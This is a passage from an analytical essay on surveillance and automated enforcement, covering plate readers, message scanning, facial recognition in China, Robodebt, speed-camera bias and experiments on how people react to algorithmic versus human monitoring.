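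Message scanning has recently produced fewer reports even though the software keeps getting cheaper, partly because cheaper software doesn't help a company that can't read its users' encrypted messages. Companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the worldwide drop partly to services adopting end-to-end encryption.

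Over the same two years, reports of grooming in the EU rose from 7,691 to 106,069. Better text-scanning software may have contributed, but a 2024 American law that required companies to report online enticement of children probably did too.

American schools have adopted similar software without much of this argument. It scans chats, emails and searches on school laptops for signs of harm, and one company, GoGuardian, covers about 25 million students, according to Quartz. No school district could have paid staff to read all of that. Some of what the software finds has also been used for purposes well beyond student safety. In a survey that Quartz cites, 6 per cent of teachers reported cases in which someone contacted the US immigration agency ICE because of monitored data.

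### Plate readers

Flock Safety's number plate readers cover about 5,000 American communities. They make 20 billion scans a month, roughly 70 for every registered vehicle in the country. Shahid (2026) writes in *Dragnet Surveillance by Design* that police departments that join Flock's network can search a vehicle's nationwide history without suspecting the driver of anything. This access gives them a reason to join that has little to do with falling costs. A small town that pays for ten cameras gets access to thousands of others, and each town that joins makes the network more useful to the rest.

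The Las Vegas police paid nothing for their equipment from Flock and the drone maker Skydio. The investor Ben Horowitz, whose firm is Flock's lead backer, and his wife donated $6.3 million of it through a police foundation, so the city council never voted on it. Shahid quotes a local organiser, Brandon Bunce, who watched the cameras go up and complained that "nobody was asked about it." Councils usually get to debate a police technology when the police ask for money to buy it. When the price falls far enough, or a donor pays, that debate may never happen.

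Towns generally buy the cameras to find stolen cars and solve burglaries, but police have also used them for other purposes. 404 Media reported in May 2025 that a Texas sheriff's office had searched for a woman who had had an abortion, using more than 83,000 cameras, some in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records later showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the foetus. Local officers have also run searches for immigration enforcement. An EFF analysis of 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies, published in November 2025, found that over 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

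Those protest searches were a tiny share of the total, and some may have concerned real crimes. But each took an officer seconds, and the town that owned a camera often didn't know what another department was using it for. Sania and colleagues argue that such fragmented systems can escape oversight because they spread responsibility among so many parties. A resident who objects to a search can complain to her own council, but the department that ran the search answers to voters elsewhere.

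Political opposition can still reverse the spread of monitoring. Austin, Texas, let its Flock contract lapse in 2025 after residents objected, although the cameras had not become more expensive or less useful to the police.

### Volunteers with doorbells

Cheaper machines have helped to create more human watchers outside institutions, although the staff view might lead one to expect fewer. *Surveillance deputies* (Brayne, Lageson and Levy, 2023) examines ordinary people who use their own labour and money to carry out surveillance for the state. The practice is old. Medieval English communities had to report each other's crimes or pay a collective fine, and in eighteenth-century northern American cities, white residents could stop any Black resident who went out after dark without a lantern.

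Brayne and colleagues' main modern example is Amazon's Ring doorbell camera. Anyone who installs one automatically joins Neighbors, an app where people post videos of visitors they find suspicious. The app had more than 10 million users in 2020, and more than 2,000 police departments have received Ring footage, usually volunteered by the owners. The householder gets some protection against thieves, Amazon gets a sale, and the police get a view of the street without paying for it. Brayne and colleagues suggest that such schemes spread most easily when the interests of the state and the volunteers align. This is a hypothesis based on examples they did not sample systematically, and they leave it to others to test.

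Volunteers also bring their own motives. The first Trump administration set up a hotline for victims of crimes connected with immigration, and callers used it to report ex-wives and business rivals. One caller accused a woman of luring customers away from her ballroom dance studio. The employees in the previous section could protect people by refusing to watch them, but volunteers have already chosen to watch.

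### Protest and facial recognition in China

All this shows that institutions see more, though not always because of cost. We can learn little from it about whether they control people better as a result. The best statistical evidence on political control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. The incidents come from a database that software compiles from news reports, and the contracts include local police forces' purchases of facial recognition. In the quarter after an outbreak of unrest, police in that area bought more facial recognition software, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

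It was harder to find out whether the facial recognition software worked. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects protests but which the police can't influence. People are more likely to protest on a fine day than in the rain. In areas that had already bought a lot of the software, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did in areas that had bought little.

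This evidence is good but indirect. Areas that bought a lot of software may also have improved their policing in other ways, and Beraja and colleagues could control only for the differences they could measure. News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors the news. If the local governments that bought the software also became better at hiding protests, the data would look much the same as if protests had fallen. Even a real fall in street protest would not show that people were less angry.

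Their other main finding is that the companies that won these contracts produced 49 per cent more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. The cost view is that cheaper software leads to more surveillance, but in China surveillance also paid for better software.

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei attributes the Chinese government's control mainly to organised people. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the Communist Party rebuilt a network that could watch potential troublemakers through local police stations, neighbourhood committees, universities and employers. Much of this network was in place before facial recognition worked. Pei estimates that informers make up around one per cent of the population, or about 14 million people. The specialised political police number at most about 100,000. China would need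 about eight million to match the Stasi's ratio of officers to residents, but it manages with far fewer because other organisations do much of the surveillance.

In this system, a neighbourhood official knows which retired teacher has been petitioning the government about a demolished house, and can visit her before a party congress to suggest that she stay at home. A camera can show the police that she has gone to the railway station, but they won't know she is someone to worry about unless someone has put her on a list or software has flagged her messages.

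Pei and Beraja may both be right, because they answer different questions. Pei explains how the government controls people at all, while Beraja and colleagues estimate what facial recognition adds where the network he describes already exists. A government that bought the same cameras but had no local police able to act on what they recorded might gain much less. So far, China's rulers have used machines to support La Boétie's six thousand subordinates rather than to replace them. That could change, because language models can now read messages at scale, which they could not do during the period that *AI-tocracy* covers or most of the history that Pei describes.

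### A thousand false alerts

Suppose a government scans one million people for signs of a planned attack, and 100 of them are planning one. The software flags 99 per cent of those 100 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That produces 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so most alerts are wrong, as with Brennan's imaginary cocaine detector. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 183 hours, or more than four and a half weeks of full-time work for one person.

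The scan itself may take minutes. If the government repeats it every day and gets a similar number of alerts each time, it needs about 23 people working eight-hour days just to read them at ten minutes each. That is only enough time to look at a file. If two officers spend half a day visiting each person flagged, one scan creates nearly 8,800 hours of work.

Cheap scanning can therefore move the bottleneck from watching to responding, and some European police forces may have reached that point. According to the European Commission's report on message scanning, Danish police received 7,556 reports in 2022 and 10,918 in 2024, while the number of cases they opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097. In 2023 Sweden ran a national operation to deal with low-priority reports, some of them waiting since 2018. Austria received 10,130 reports from NCMEC in 2022 and 18,276 in 2024, and its police identified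 six children from them in each of those years.

Denmark's figures don't show why its police opened fewer cases. They may have run out of staff, or the extra reports may have been less useful. Nobody knows how many convictions resulted from the almost 709,000 reports in 2024, because several countries sent the Commission incomplete figures or none. Breyer goes too far in arguing from this that scanning mostly produces noise. The Commission says that thousands of children were identified over the period, though some countries' totals include children whom the police found without any scanning. The Commission accepts that it can't give a definite answer on whether the scanning is proportionate.

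A government with too many alerts can hire more reviewers, or raise the threshold for an alert and miss more real targets. It can also have a second model check the first one's alerts. Suppose the second model throws out 95 per cent of the false alerts and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones. Officers would then have about 144 alerts, about 94 of them correct, and could read them in 24 hours. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. If both mistake a crime novelist's notes for a plan, the false alert still reaches an officer.

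### When software also does the follow-up

Officers still have to visit or arrest the people who remain, but many penalties don't require an officer. Software can suspend an account, stop a payment or send a demand for money, so an institution that uses it this way can act on every alert. When Australia's welfare agency automated its debt checks under the Robodebt scheme, it went from about 20,000 interventions a year to about 20,000 a week.

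In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used pandemic health codes against protesters. Customers of several rural banks were travelling there to demand their frozen savings. Everyone in China needed a green code on their phone to board a train or enter a building, and the officials turned the customers' codes red. The city's own investigation found that they had done this to 1,317 people, and the city punished five officials. The police would have needed a great many officers to stop that many travellers one by one. With the health codes, guards and station staff could stop them just by following the usual rule about red codes. The tactic still caused a national scandal, because the customers talked to one another and found that people with no connection to the banks had kept their green codes.

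Automating the response shifts much of the work of sorting true alerts from false ones to the people the software has flagged. In the example above, reviewers would have spent 183 hours checking the alerts before anyone faced a penalty. If the government instead froze all 1,099 people's bank accounts without review, the thousand innocent people would have to prove their innocence. At two hours per appeal, they would spend 2,000 hours, almost eleven times as long as the review, and none of that time would appear in the government's budget.

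## Whether automation removes discretion or moves it

When software freezes a thousand bank accounts, no official considers whether any one customer deserves it, but somebody has already chosen how suspicious an account must look before the software freezes it. Supporters and opponents of automation often agree that it removes officials' discretion, and disagree only about whether that is good. But some of that discretion seems to have moved to whoever chose the threshold.

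### Caseworkers and system designers

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky argued that front-line officials, whom he called "street-level bureaucrats", make policy through their decisions in individual cases. Suppose a student can get a larger grant if her parents are unwilling to support her. An official has to decide whether a father who has stopped answering letters counts as unwilling. Once the office has settled this and many similar questions, its decisions amount to a policy that legislators didn't write.

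Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, trace what happened to such decisions at two Dutch agencies. The officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They knew most of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave one girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education.

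The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each step that a computer took over forced the office to standardise the step before it. Printed decisions, for example, needed fixed categories, which in turn needed fixed questions on the form. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided each application automatically, and a person assessed it only if the student objected.

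Dutch speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a driver could let him off with a warning. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver didn't pay, a prosecutor and then a judge could each consider the circumstances. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. Drivers could still appeal to a prosecutor, but the prosecutor could no longer treat a missing road sign as a reason to reduce the fine.

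Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. The officials who handled cases have mostly gone, and the people who design the software and link the databases make the important decisions. They have to decide what a vague term means and which exceptions the software will recognise. Those who built the student grants system, for example, had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

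A caseworker could both interpret a rule and make an exception to it for one person, and these two powers are easy to confuse. Under automation, designers interpret the rule for everyone at once. The power to make exceptions can disappear unless the agency keeps someone who is able to use it. Bovens and Zouridis therefore recommend hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances that the software doesn't cover.

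"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002) studied two agencies that applied detailed if-then rules to huge numbers of similar cases, and it left open whether policing, nursing or teaching would change in the same way. Software in 2002 could not apply a standard as vague as "undue hardship", but a language model can, so an agency could now automate some discretionary decisions too. Someone at the agency would still have to specify how much hardship is enough, or leave that decision to the model.

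### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

A speed limit seems like one of the easiest rules to turn into code. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), an experiment with 52 programmers. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks to write programs that would issue mock speeding tickets. They all used the same record of a Toyota Prius's speeds on a commute and the same list of speed limits along the route.

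The researchers asked one group to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. They gave a third group a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* reports that the number of tickets the programs issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A program that applied the limit literally could issue more than 500 tickets for an hour's drive, according to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). The same route had at most two police cars on any day, and often none. A programmer who followed the intent of the law would instead tolerate minor infractions, as most traffic officers do.

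This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a car's computer takes ten speed readings, one second apart, on a road with a 30 mph limit: 29, 31, 32, 31, 30, 29, 31, 36, 31 and 29.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for every reading above 30 | 6 |
| One for each unbroken spell above 30 | 2 |
| One for each unbroken spell above 35 | 1 |
| One for each unbroken spell above 40 | 0 |

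A law that only sets a limit of 30 doesn't specify which of these rules the programmer should use. Legislators had no reason to define what counts as one offence, because an officer with a radar gun measured each passing car once. They also didn't need to specify how much speeding to ignore, because officers decided that themselves. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even with its cruise control set at the limit, so a program with no tolerance would have fined a driver who was trying to obey.

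The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own code. All but one said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The other said yes, provided she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much professional systems would differ, because the students had no legal training and a real agency would test its software before fining anyone. A police force would also apply one program to everybody, which is better than letting each officer pick a personal threshold. But drivers might never learn that someone had chosen between six tickets and none. The researchers concluded that someone with real rule-making authority should make such decisions, and they warned against leaving them to an outside contractor.

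Programmers can write leniency into code as well as severity. Hartzog and colleagues note that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of a tenth or a fifth of a second. Every driver gets the same one. Hartzog and colleagues still want to keep human judgment in the system. They argue that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming the police would enforce them patchily, so an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should preserve some inefficiency at another. Whether that protects people fairly depends on who benefits from the inefficiency.

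### A discount at nine miles an hour

Florida's speeding fines jump when a driver reaches ten miles an hour over the limit. Officers can choose what speed to write on the ticket, and they often write nine over. The fine for nine over is $135 in most counties, according to UCLA Economics' *Racial Bias in Policing*.

In *A Few Bad Apples*, Goncalves and Mello (2021) measured leniency by looking at how often officers rounded speeds down on tickets. Drivers' real speeds should spread fairly smoothly across nine, ten and eleven mph over the limit, so if tickets cluster at exactly nine, officers must be rounding down. White drivers got 34 per cent of their tickets at nine over, compared with 25 per cent for minority drivers, according to Gigafact's *Is there evidence of racial disparities in traffic stops in Florida?*. Goncalves and Mello estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated, too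 many to blame on a few individuals.

Their method starts with drivers who already have tickets, so it cannot detect bias in whom officers stop. A later study of Lyft drivers in Florida, *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), avoided this problem by using phone location data to measure the speed of all the drivers, including those the police did not stop. It covered 222,838 drivers and more than 19 million location readings. Minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding citation at the same speed. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), they also paid up to 34 per cent more in fines, although the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove.

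Officers could overlook an offence, but they mostly did so for other people rather than for these drivers. A speed camera has no means of letting some drivers off and not others.

The best comparison of camera and police enforcement comes from Chicago. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) estimated the racial mix of drivers on the city's streets and compared it with the racial mix of those who got camera tickets and those the police stopped. Camera tickets matched the mix of drivers much more closely than police stops did. In the Chicago Defender article *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, the researchers reported that on roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 per cent of the camera tickets but made up about 70 per cent of police stops.

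This is strong evidence for cameras, with some qualifications. Black drivers were still somewhat more likely than others to get a camera ticket. Police also stop people for reasons other than speeding, so police stops and camera tickets don't cover exactly the same conduct. And the comparison includes only roads that have cameras, so it doesn't assess the decision about where to put them.

Where a city places its cameras greatly affects who gets tickets. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority-Black and majority-Hispanic ZIP codes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas between 2015 and 2019. Such a disparity can arise even if each camera treats every passing car alike. If a city puts nine cameras in one district and one in another, residents of the first district will get most of the tickets.

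Police chiefs make a similar choice when they decide where to send patrols. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared speeding stops with actual driving in ten American cities. After the researchers adjusted for how much people drove and sped, police in Mesa, Arizona, made more stops in areas with larger non-white populations, while police in Houston made more in whiter areas. On average across the ten cities, police made slightly more stops in areas with larger non-white populations. Replacing patrols with cameras would not by itself correct these disparities, because someone at headquarters would still choose which streets to monitor.

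Flat fines also burden poorer drivers more, and a camera cannot detect who is poor. A $100 ticket takes 20 per cent of the weekly pay of someone who earns $500 a week, but 4 per cent for someone who earns $2,500. An officer might let the poorer driver off with a warning if she explained that she couldn't afford the fine. A legislature could adjust every driver's fine to income, but until it does, an automated system will charge both drivers the full amount.

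### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when officials lose the chance to question a bad rule. Benefit recipients report their earnings every fortnight because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office often had only an annual total. Robodebt's software divided that total into equal fortnightly amounts, treated them as the person's actual earnings, and compared them with what the person had reported. If the recipient could not prove the averaged figures wrong, the benefits agency demanded money back.

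Suppose a woman works for the first half of the year and then loses her job. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150.

1. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, and claims nothing.
2. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, says so truthfully, and receives the full A$550 each time.
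3. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and concludes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year.
4. On that income, her benefit should have fallen by half of A$850, or A$425 a fortnight.
5. The software multiplies A$425 by 13 and sends her a demand for A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

The software has also underestimated her earnings in the first half of the year, but this doesn't cancel out the other error because she wasn't claiming benefits then. People with irregular work were therefore the most likely to receive false debts, and they are also among the most likely to need benefits.

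Before Robodebt, compliance officers compared tax records with benefit claims and sometimes used averages. But an officer who found a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips, work out what the person had earned in each fortnight and drop the case if the figures agreed. Robodebt largely removed these checks and left recipients to find payslips that might be several years old. This let the agency make as many interventions in a week as it had once made in a year.

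Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department with examples of how the system was producing wrong debts. An officer with her knowledge could once have corrected each of those cases herself. Under the scheme, she had to persuade the people who ran it, and they kept it going for more than two years after she wrote.

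The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it "neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

The government announced refunds of A$721 million in 2020, and the following year the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. According to the court, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In September 2025, after the victims' lawyers reopened the case using evidence from the Royal Commission, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

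Ministers and senior officials had wide discretion in designing Robodebt, and they used it to remove the clerks' discretion that would have exposed their mistake. Someone who thinks only law and purpose matter could fairly say that automation wasn't the real fault, because the rule was unlawful and a clerk with a calculator could have produced the same false debt. The software did simple arithmetic and was nowhere near AI. But without it, clerks would have had to send hundreds of thousands of debt demands, and many would have spoken to the people who received them. Some would have asked for a payslip, as officers did before.

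### Warnings without a supervisor

Employers can design discipline in the same way. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (The Verge, 2019) gives details from a letter that Amazon's lawyer wrote during a labour dispute in Baltimore. The company's software tracked how fast each warehouse employee worked and how long they went without scanning a package. It then generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". The warehouse had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in a little over a year.

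Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, and that it did not dismiss people for poor performance without first offering them support and training. An override gives a supervisor some discretion, since she can cancel a man's warning if she knows he fell behind because his scanner broke. But in an older warehouse, he would have been punished only if a supervisor acted. Now the warning stands unless she cancels it, so a supervisor who is too busy or timid to act no longer spares him.

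Whether managers can use an override also depends on how well they understand the software. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) reports a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. Ninety per cent of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79 per cent of firms in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. Many managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but 28 per cent were concerned that it was unclear who was accountable when a tool got something wrong, and 27 per cent that they couldn't easily follow its logic.

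A manager who can't follow the reasoning behind a score can still overrule it if she knows a fact that is missing from the software's data, such as the broken scanner. She will find it much harder to argue that the software weighted the facts badly. If her own boss asks why she ignored the score, she has to defend her judgment against a number that neither of them can explain. The firm may have left her formally free to overrule scores while making it risky for her to do so.

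### Mercy to one driver, prejudice to another

The Florida officer who writes a ticket for nine miles per hour over the limit instead of fifteen is being merciful, and someone watching that stop would see only kindness. The prejudice becomes visible when researchers compare thousands of stops and find that officers show white drivers this mercy more often. Because the same act can be both merciful and prejudiced, it is hard to keep the mercy and remove the prejudice simply by choosing better officers.

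A more useful distinction is whether the official's reason relates to the rule's purpose. A missing road sign is a good reason to cancel a speeding fine, because the driver had no fair warning. Months without work are a good reason to doubt an average income. But a driver's race has no bearing on how dangerous the speeding was, and a girl's ability to sew has little bearing on what it costs her to study. Discretion served people best when officials learned something relevant that the rule had left out, and worst when they had little to go on except the person's appearance. Traffic stops are often of the second kind, which may be why automation works well there and badly in benefit offices.

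Automation can also make treatment equal in more than one way. Florida could end its officers' discount and charge every driver for the full speed, or it could give everyone the discount by programming a tolerance into the system. Either would treat white and minority drivers alike, but the first would raise fines for drivers of every race, while the second would give everyone the leniency that white drivers already receive more often. Someone still has to choose between them, and whoever sets the tolerance will affect far more drivers than any one officer could.

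Concentrating discretion in this way can make errors easier to correct. To correct the bias that Goncalves and Mello found, Florida would have to change the behaviour of hundreds of officers, or move the lenient ones to where they would most reduce the gap. A designer's error is in one place, so a court can end it for everyone. In November 2019, in a case brought by one woman, Deanna Amato, the Australian government conceded that it had no lawful basis for the debt it had calculated from her average income. The whole scheme, which had been sending out demands for about four years, then collapsed.

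## How people respond to being watched by machines

Deanna Amato took the government to court over her false debt, but most people respond to surveillance in smaller ways. A call-centre worker might stick rigidly to the script or look for another job, and someone with an embarrassing illness might decide not to look it up. Two of the four views lead to opposite predictions. People should mind machines less than a human supervisor if surveillance by machine is gentler, but more if they count on whoever is watching to understand them and show mercy. Experiments have produced evidence for both predictions.

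### Less judged by an algorithm

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments with 3,499 participants. In the first, 117 students agreed to try out an app that would track their behaviour during a standardised test and text them feedback. The students believed they were choosing whether an algorithm or a human analyst would analyse the data, and 79 per cent chose the algorithm. After the test, 17 per cent of those who thought only an algorithm was tracking them mentioned worries about being judged, compared with 36 per cent of those who thought a person was involved.

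In the second experiment, 215 business students rated two job offers with the same pay in the same city. Both employers made staff wear badges that recorded their social interactions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.54 if an algorithm controlled the badge and 2.66 if an analyst did, both below the midpoint of 4. They expected to worry less about disapproval under the algorithm and to feel slightly more autonomy, the sense that their actions were their own choice.

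The preference for software shrank when each participant read about only one kind of tracking. Software scored 1.29 and 0.88 points higher in the first two experiments, where participants compared both kinds, but 0.40 and 0.51 points higher in two later ones without that comparison. Employers rarely let workers choose who monitors them, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide to how workers would respond. In one of the later experiments, 1,003 adults imagined an optional smartwatch scheme at an airline call centre. Software scored higher whether the watch tracked their work or their health, partly because they thought its feedback would be less biased.

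### A theme park on Zoom

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found nearly the reverse. They first asked 107 people to recall one time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person had. Participants remembered feeling less autonomy and more desire to resist under AI, and both differences were about 0.3 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. This first result is weak evidence because the two occasions could have differed in many other ways, for example if someone recalled a kind teacher and an exam program that accused her of cheating.

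The next two studies were better controlled. Groups of students met on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park, while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored them. The feed was a Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a complaint that it had too few ideas. Each student then invented attractions for the park alone.

In the first of these studies, with 157 students, those monitored by a supposed AI came up with 6.1 attractions on average, against 8.4 for those monitored by a research assistant, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. About 31 per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the other group. But the conditions also differed in other ways, because the assistant visited and spoke to the students, while the AI account stayed throughout and sent text. Schlund and Zitek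 removed these differences in a second study with 117 students. The gap in the number of ideas narrowed to 0.43 standard deviations, and the students under AI reported less autonomy, by 0.70 standard deviations. Seven of the 60 students under AI criticised the monitoring, while none of the 57 under a person did. One student in the first study had correctly complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate", but the human's message was just as arbitrary.

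Schlund and Zitek think people restrict their behaviour because they expect software to misread them. They cite a student who tried to sit like a mannequin during exams so that the monitoring software would not mistake her movements for cheating. People also tend to overestimate how well others understand their intentions, so they may worry too little about being misread by a human watcher. The sense of lost autonomy statistically accounted for the students' extra criticism but not for their coming up with fewer ideas. They may have had fewer ideas simply because they found the AI distracting.

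*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) supports part of this explanation. It reports three rounds of surveys of 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance trusted the platform less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy, and these attitudes shaped whether they intended to comply or resist. The damage to trust and perceived fairness was greater among workers who felt that the system took their behaviour out of context, but their privacy worries increased less, perhaps because they thought such a system revealed less about them. The survey did not compare algorithms with human supervisors, who might have caused just as much distrust.

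### Feedback or evaluation

Schlund and Zitek explain the conflict with the earlier experiments by distinguishing feedback for a person's own use from evaluation by someone else. Suppose a fitness watch fails to count a bicycle ride. If only the wearer sees the result, she can ignore it because she knows it is wrong, and she doesn't have to face a human coach's opinion. If her insurer uses the result to set her premium, she may be stuck with the mistake. People would therefore feel freer with software than with a human observer in the first case, and less free in the second.

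In one study, 814 Americans imagined selling products by phone while an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. The stated purpose was either to evaluate them or to give them feedback to help them develop. Raveendhran and Fast had already run a similar test with 1,101 employed adults, who imagined wearing a badge at work. Some read that the company would use the badge data for business and personnel decisions, and others read that it would use the data only for feedback. The table gives the average scores from both studies, on scales from 1 to 7.

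| Study and measure | Purpose | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek: sense of autonomy | Feedback | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Schlund and Zitek: sense of autonomy | Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Raveendhran and Fast: willingness to accept | Feedback | 3.28 | 2.81 |
| Raveendhran and Fast: willingness to accept | Personnel decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |

The top half of the table fits the explanation, because software reduced autonomy only when the purpose was evaluation. The small difference in its favour for feedback could be chance. Participants under an evaluating algorithm also said they were more likely to quit, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The bottom half does not fit, because people still preferred software when their jobs were at stake, and the purpose did not reliably change how much they preferred it.

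One possible reason is that the machines were doing different steps. In the badge experiment, software analysed the data and the company made the decisions, while the call-centre participants could easily imagine an algorithm grading them. People may be content for a machine to collect and sift information about them but want a person to judge and decide. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that workers who accept tracking by software may still object if it makes personnel decisions on its own. This is only a guess, since neither study varied the step, and people can accept a badge without feeling free while wearing it.

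### Control by a boss or a coin toss

Most of these results are about what people say, but Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, measured what people do when money is involved. They paired 244 workers, nearly all students, with 244 bosses. In each of five rounds, a worker had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 on-screen sliders to their midpoints and earned about six cents for each success. Before each round, either the boss or an algorithm decided whether to impose control. Under control, a worker who fell short of a minimum number of sliders (4, 13 or 26, depending on the group) earned nothing. The algorithm chose at random, though the workers did not know this.

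Workers completed about 2.4 more sliders when a human boss imposed control than when the boss left them alone, on an average of roughly 28. Control by the algorithm made almost no difference. Workers under control performed about equally well whoever had imposed it, but those whom a human boss had chosen not to control completed about two fewer sliders than those whom the algorithm had left alone. Both gaps narrowly missed statistical significance. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had expected workers to repay a boss's trust by working harder.

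Freelancers on Upwork reacted similarly. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20 per cent when they were allowed to switch off monitoring software without being told why. It did not fall when they were told they had earned this through good work. Workers may take a boss's decision to stop checking as a sign of trust or of indifference, and an explanation can make clear which is meant.

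After the slider task, each worker could send some of 100 points to the boss. The researchers tripled whatever the worker sent, and the boss decided how much to return, so sending points required trust. Workers who had faced control were less likely to send anything. The paper's abstract attributes this to human control, but the detailed results show no reliable difference between human and algorithmic control. Only 23 of the 240 workers in this analysis sent nothing, so the finding depends on a small group. Workers also said that human control reduced their motivation and algorithmic control did not, but only human control raised output.

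### Adding a supervisor

In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked a representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults to rate the job of an imaginary 40-year-old assembly-line worker, then to rate it again after reading about a new safety system that constantly monitored for faulty machines, missing protective gear and signs of fatigue. Some respondents read that human supervisors did the monitoring, others that AI did it, and the rest that AI did it with human supervisors.

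Respondents expected the worker to be less satisfied under AI than under human supervisors, by 0.15 standard deviations, or about a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale. Combining AI with human supervisors lowered expected satisfaction by 0.12 standard deviations, so keeping people in the system barely helped. Both AI systems lowered perceived respect for the worker's dignity and privacy much more, by around 0.4 standard deviations. Respondents did not think AI was less effective at preventing accidents, or that the worker deserved higher pay for tolerating it.

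The badge experiments, which seem to contradict this, made a different comparison. In Raveendhran and Fast's human condition, the badge still recorded everything and a person then looked at the data. They therefore compared a machine alone with a machine and a person, while Nikolova also included human supervision without a machine. People might like human supervisors best and still see no benefit in having someone from human resources read what a badge has recorded. The Dutch respondents were also rating someone else's job, and about half of them did not work.

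### What people stop reading

People also change their behaviour when nobody is evaluating their work. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or conduct because someone may be watching. The usual legal account is that they weigh the risk of punishment and decide to keep quiet. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2025) instead proposes a "conformity theory", in which people often follow those around them without deciding to. Chen's review of the book (*Book review*, 2026) compares this to passengers who queue at a bus stop although no law requires it.

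Some of the evidence comes from records of what people read and search for online. Penney tells Hendrix (2026) in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* that he found a chilling effect when he compared Wikipedia traffic before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Researchers at MIT found a similar effect in Google searches for sensitive terms. Penney and the law professor Danielle Citron later found another in searches and Wikipedia traffic after the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* ruling ended the constitutional right to abortion.

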